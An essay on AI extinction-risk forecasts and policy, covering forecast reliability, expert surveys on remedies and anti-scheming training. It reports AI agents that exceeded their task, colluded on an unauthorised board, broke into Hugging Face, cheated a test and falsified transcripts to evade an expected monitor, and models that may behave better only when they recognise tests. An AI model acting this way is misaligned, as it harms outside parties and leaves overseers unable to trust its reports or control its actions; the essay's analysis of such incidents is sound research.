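Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. For asteroids, the first two methods work together. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would cause a global famine. For extinction caused by AI, there are no comparable past events and no such theory, so forecasters can rely only on their judgement.

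Estimates of the risk differ enormously. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put it at 12% or more, and a quarter of its superforecasters put it so close to zero that the bar was invisible on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that for rare events we can't decide whom to trust by looking at past accuracy, as we normally could.

Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious forecaster goes wrong on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Let ε be the lowest figure this forecaster will give. Under a common scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed to show reliably which of the two is better is roughly

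1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million.

A forecaster could therefore put a one-in-a-million danger at 1% and still keep an excellent record. The same rule infinitely penalizes anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

The example assumes that the two people forecast different events, most of them not rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true chances below 1%, a similar calculation gives about a thousand forecasts. So testing people's skill with small probabilities is more feasible than the example suggests. But someone who is good at predicting rare floods or bankruptcies might be bad at predicting what a superintelligent machine would do.

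Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people owes them reasons they could accept, and that even an expert's guess is not such a reason. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it either. The reply is fair, since no past cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction, although they promised to argue for it elsewhere.

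Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something given whatever evidence they have. That criticism largely misses their argument, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events but object to governments using such probabilities without a justification.

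How much the forecasts' unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a small grant for safety research is justified if the risk is above 0.01%, while halting AI development is justified only if the risk is above 2%. Every median in the table is above 0.01%, so a funder can make the grant without knowing which is right. The medians fall on both sides of 2%, so the poor quality of the forecasts is a serious problem when deciding on a halt.

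Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe usually includes the forecaster's guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected a spacecraft to deflect it, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but cancelling the spacecraft would be a terrible idea. For an asteroid, we can separate the danger from the expected response by asking what would happen if nobody intervened. This is much harder for AI because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them, so it isn't clear what a world without prevention would look like.

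Some panel members wrote that they gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. A low estimate of the risk may therefore reflect confidence in a remedy, and anyone who used that estimate as a reason to do nothing would undermine part of its basis.

Better records of present harms would not resolve the uncertainty in forecasts of AI catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers counting deaths from AI so far and extending the trend. There have been too few deaths for a reliable trend, and the calculation would probably give a very low chance of extinction. It would also be based on present technology, while the dispute is about systems that don't exist yet.

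### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

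OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents working on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, and found that agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task.

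This record is much better evidence than a newspaper report about an AI failure, because investigators could read what the agents did and wrote and had a rough estimate of how many were launched. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% joined the message board. But the agents copied and directed one another, and while one agent was active, it gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. For estimating how often something like this will happen again, the incident is therefore closer to a single event than to 1,200 independent failures.

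The investigation had weaknesses too. METR relied on data that OpenAI supplied and let the company remove confidential details, though METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. It gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The incident also provides some evidence about remedies. Isolation was supposed to prevent the agents from cooperating, but it failed. The agents also reasoned as if an automated judge would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, though OpenAI had not set up that check. This expectation did not stop them from cheating, but it led them to look for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. A company that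 relies on monitoring therefore has to consider whether a system might respond by hiding what it does.

The investigators' organisation had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones examined in depth, preferably by independent researchers.

Before 2026, a critic could reasonably have called it speculative that AI agents would exceed their instructions, cooperate against their developer's wishes and break into another company. All three are now documented harms, so someone whose rule is to put documented harms first has to include them.

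The incident does not show that people would permanently lose control of such systems. The activity on the message board died down within days, after many of the agents' runs had ended, and the agents were trying to pass a test. The incident is even weaker evidence about extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Whatever destroyed the world's institutions would need another way to kill every survivor.

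Critics doubt that AI would have the means to cause a catastrophe. A common suggestion is that it could create a deadly pathogen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that designing a virus is far from producing one and that the attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The claim that AI will cause extinction at some unspecified date is very hard to test, but parts of the argument for it can be tested. For example, the July incident refuted, as a general rule, the claim that agents will not take an action they recognise as outside their task.

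How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a person thought the chance was 3%, and considers a break-in like this twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The odds go from 3 to 97 to 6 to 97, so the probability rises to 5.8%. A superforecaster who started at 0.38% and made the same judgment about the break-in would end at 0.76%. Someone who thinks careless testing would have led to such an incident in either kind of world should hardly change their estimate. The incident therefore may not bring the two camps closer together, even if they agree on every fact about it.

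### Expert opinion on remedies

Researchers who survey experts about AI catastrophe usually ask only how likely it is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also asked what prevention might achieve. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts anonymously in three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would have catastrophic results by 2030, first if governments and organisations continued as they were, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the danger.

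| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is a rough expert guess at tractability. If that guess were right, ordinary precautions could prevent about half of these catastrophes, and someone who accepted the risk estimates would have good reason to fund them.

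The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures brief, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The average answer shows that the experts don't regard the situation as hopeless, but it doesn't identify a specific policy for legislators to enact.

Catastrophe also has a broad meaning here. It includes any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack would qualify even if it killed no one. That helps explain why these five-year probabilities are so much higher than the tournament's figures for extinction over most of a century.

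The estimates fell most, in percentage points, for some of the risks that had started highest. Saeri and colleagues say this could mean that the experts consider those risks easier to reduce, or just that larger numbers have further to fall. But the risk that started lowest had the largest proportional fall in the table, so the starting level can't be the whole explanation. The experts may believe that rules applying to every company would greatly reduce the pressure to cut corners.

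That belief assumes somebody would impose the rules. The experts held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for reducing the risks, but a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the loss itself while everyone shares the benefit. An evaluator would therefore worry at least as much about whether anyone would implement the measures as about whether they work in principle.

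Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, did survey specialists about named measures. The specialists particularly favoured reporting safety incidents and, before a model's release, assessing its risks and having outsiders audit it. These measures are specific enough for governments to adopt and researchers to study. But these are only the specialists' expectations of what would work. New York City's law on hiring software also required independent audits and achieved little.

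Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found broad agreement among researchers in the 2023 survey that research to minimise the risks of AI deserved higher priority. People can support research because they don't know what would work, so their support is weak evidence that the research will succeed.

### Experiments on models

Researchers cannot run a controlled trial of whether a safeguard prevents AI catastrophe, because there is only one world, but they can run trials on AI models and repeat them cheaply. They usually identify a behaviour that might contribute to a catastrophe, train a model to avoid it, and test the model before and after the training.

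Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce covert behaviour, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the person it is working for. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes how they gave models written principles against acting covertly and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. When they tested the models in many situations unlike those used in training, covert behaviour was much rarer than before, though it did not disappear.

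That is evidence for a remedy. Its main weakness is that the models also became more likely to remark that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the models' reasoning to make such remarks more or less common, the models behaved covertly less often when they recognised a test. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. Before training, it recognises 20% of tests, so researchers observe covert behaviour in 8% of them. Training doesn't change how it acts in either case, but it now recognises 90% of tests. Researchers therefore observe covert behaviour in only 1% of tests, an eightfold reduction, even though the model behaves no better with users.

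If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests.) At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. This might be acceptable for an ordinary product, but it is less reassuring if a single failure could be irreversible.

The larger difficulty is that covert behaviour in a test is a proxy, something researchers measure because they can't measure what they care about. HAPIN's gas stoves greatly reduced smoke exposure, also a proxy, without clearly reducing severe pneumonia. To help prevent an AI catastrophe, the training would have to work outside tests, keep working as companies modified the model, and work on later, much more capable systems. Covert behaviour would also have to be one of the main ways a catastrophe could happen. If companies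 caused one by knowingly giving an obedient system too much power, honest models might not prevent it.

NASA faced a smaller version of this problem when it tested asteroid deflection on Dimorphos, which posed no threat to Earth. Momentum works the same way on a dangerous asteroid, so the engineers could apply much of what they learned to one. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a safeguard's effect changes as AI systems become more capable.

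Researchers can narrow the gap without waiting for a disaster. Before a company releases a new model, researchers could record a prediction of how well an existing safeguard will work on it, then test that prediction. If the safeguard kept working over several generations of models, they would have more reason to rely on it for the next. They could also compare test results with failures in use, now that companies have incidents to report. If better scores on a test of obedience went with fewer unauthorised actions by AI agents in use, the test would be a more credible proxy for that harm, though not for extinction.

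### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, rapid advances in AI may leave them unprepared or unable to prevent the harm.

The dilemma involves uncertainty about both whether the danger is real and whether a given measure would work against it. More evidence of danger would help only with the first question. It might even lead to a worse remedy if governments responded to a frightening incident by adopting the first proposal available.

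Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against demanding strong proof of harm before regulating. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the evidence was incomplete. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so they could benefit from a standard of proof that only they can meet. Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document risks and give outside researchers access. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, also want policy to generate evidence as well as respond to it. They favour testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for independent researchers who look for faults.

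Rules of this kind are a sensible response to doubt about the size of the danger. Whether they also help resolve doubt about remedies depends on what they require. If companies had to report incidents, researchers could see how often agents exceed their authority. To learn whether a new safeguard made such incidents rarer, researchers would also need to know how widely companies used the agents and when each company introduced the safeguard. A register without those details would have the same weakness as the AI Incident Database.

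On 12 June 2026, with the dispute unresolved, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose survey closed two days earlier, gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

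Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates of the risk and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Better containment of AI agents would pass this test, because agents have already broken into an outside company and could do it again whether or not worse harms follow. Researchers can also count its results within months. Independent investigations of serious incidents would probably pass too. People whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a hundred could support both measures.

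However, the test is too strict to be the only one. Insurance fails it, because the premiums are lost if the house never burns down. A spacecraft for deflecting asteroids also fails, because it would be of little use if no asteroid were coming. A reader of the essay argued that governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high. Containment that works on today's agents might not work on much more capable ones, and a government that adopted only measures it would want anyway might have nothing ready for that case.

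A government could add inexpensive preparations that would matter only if the danger were real, such as research on controlling more capable systems or plans for quickly shutting down a dangerous one. It would accept that some of the money might achieve nothing.
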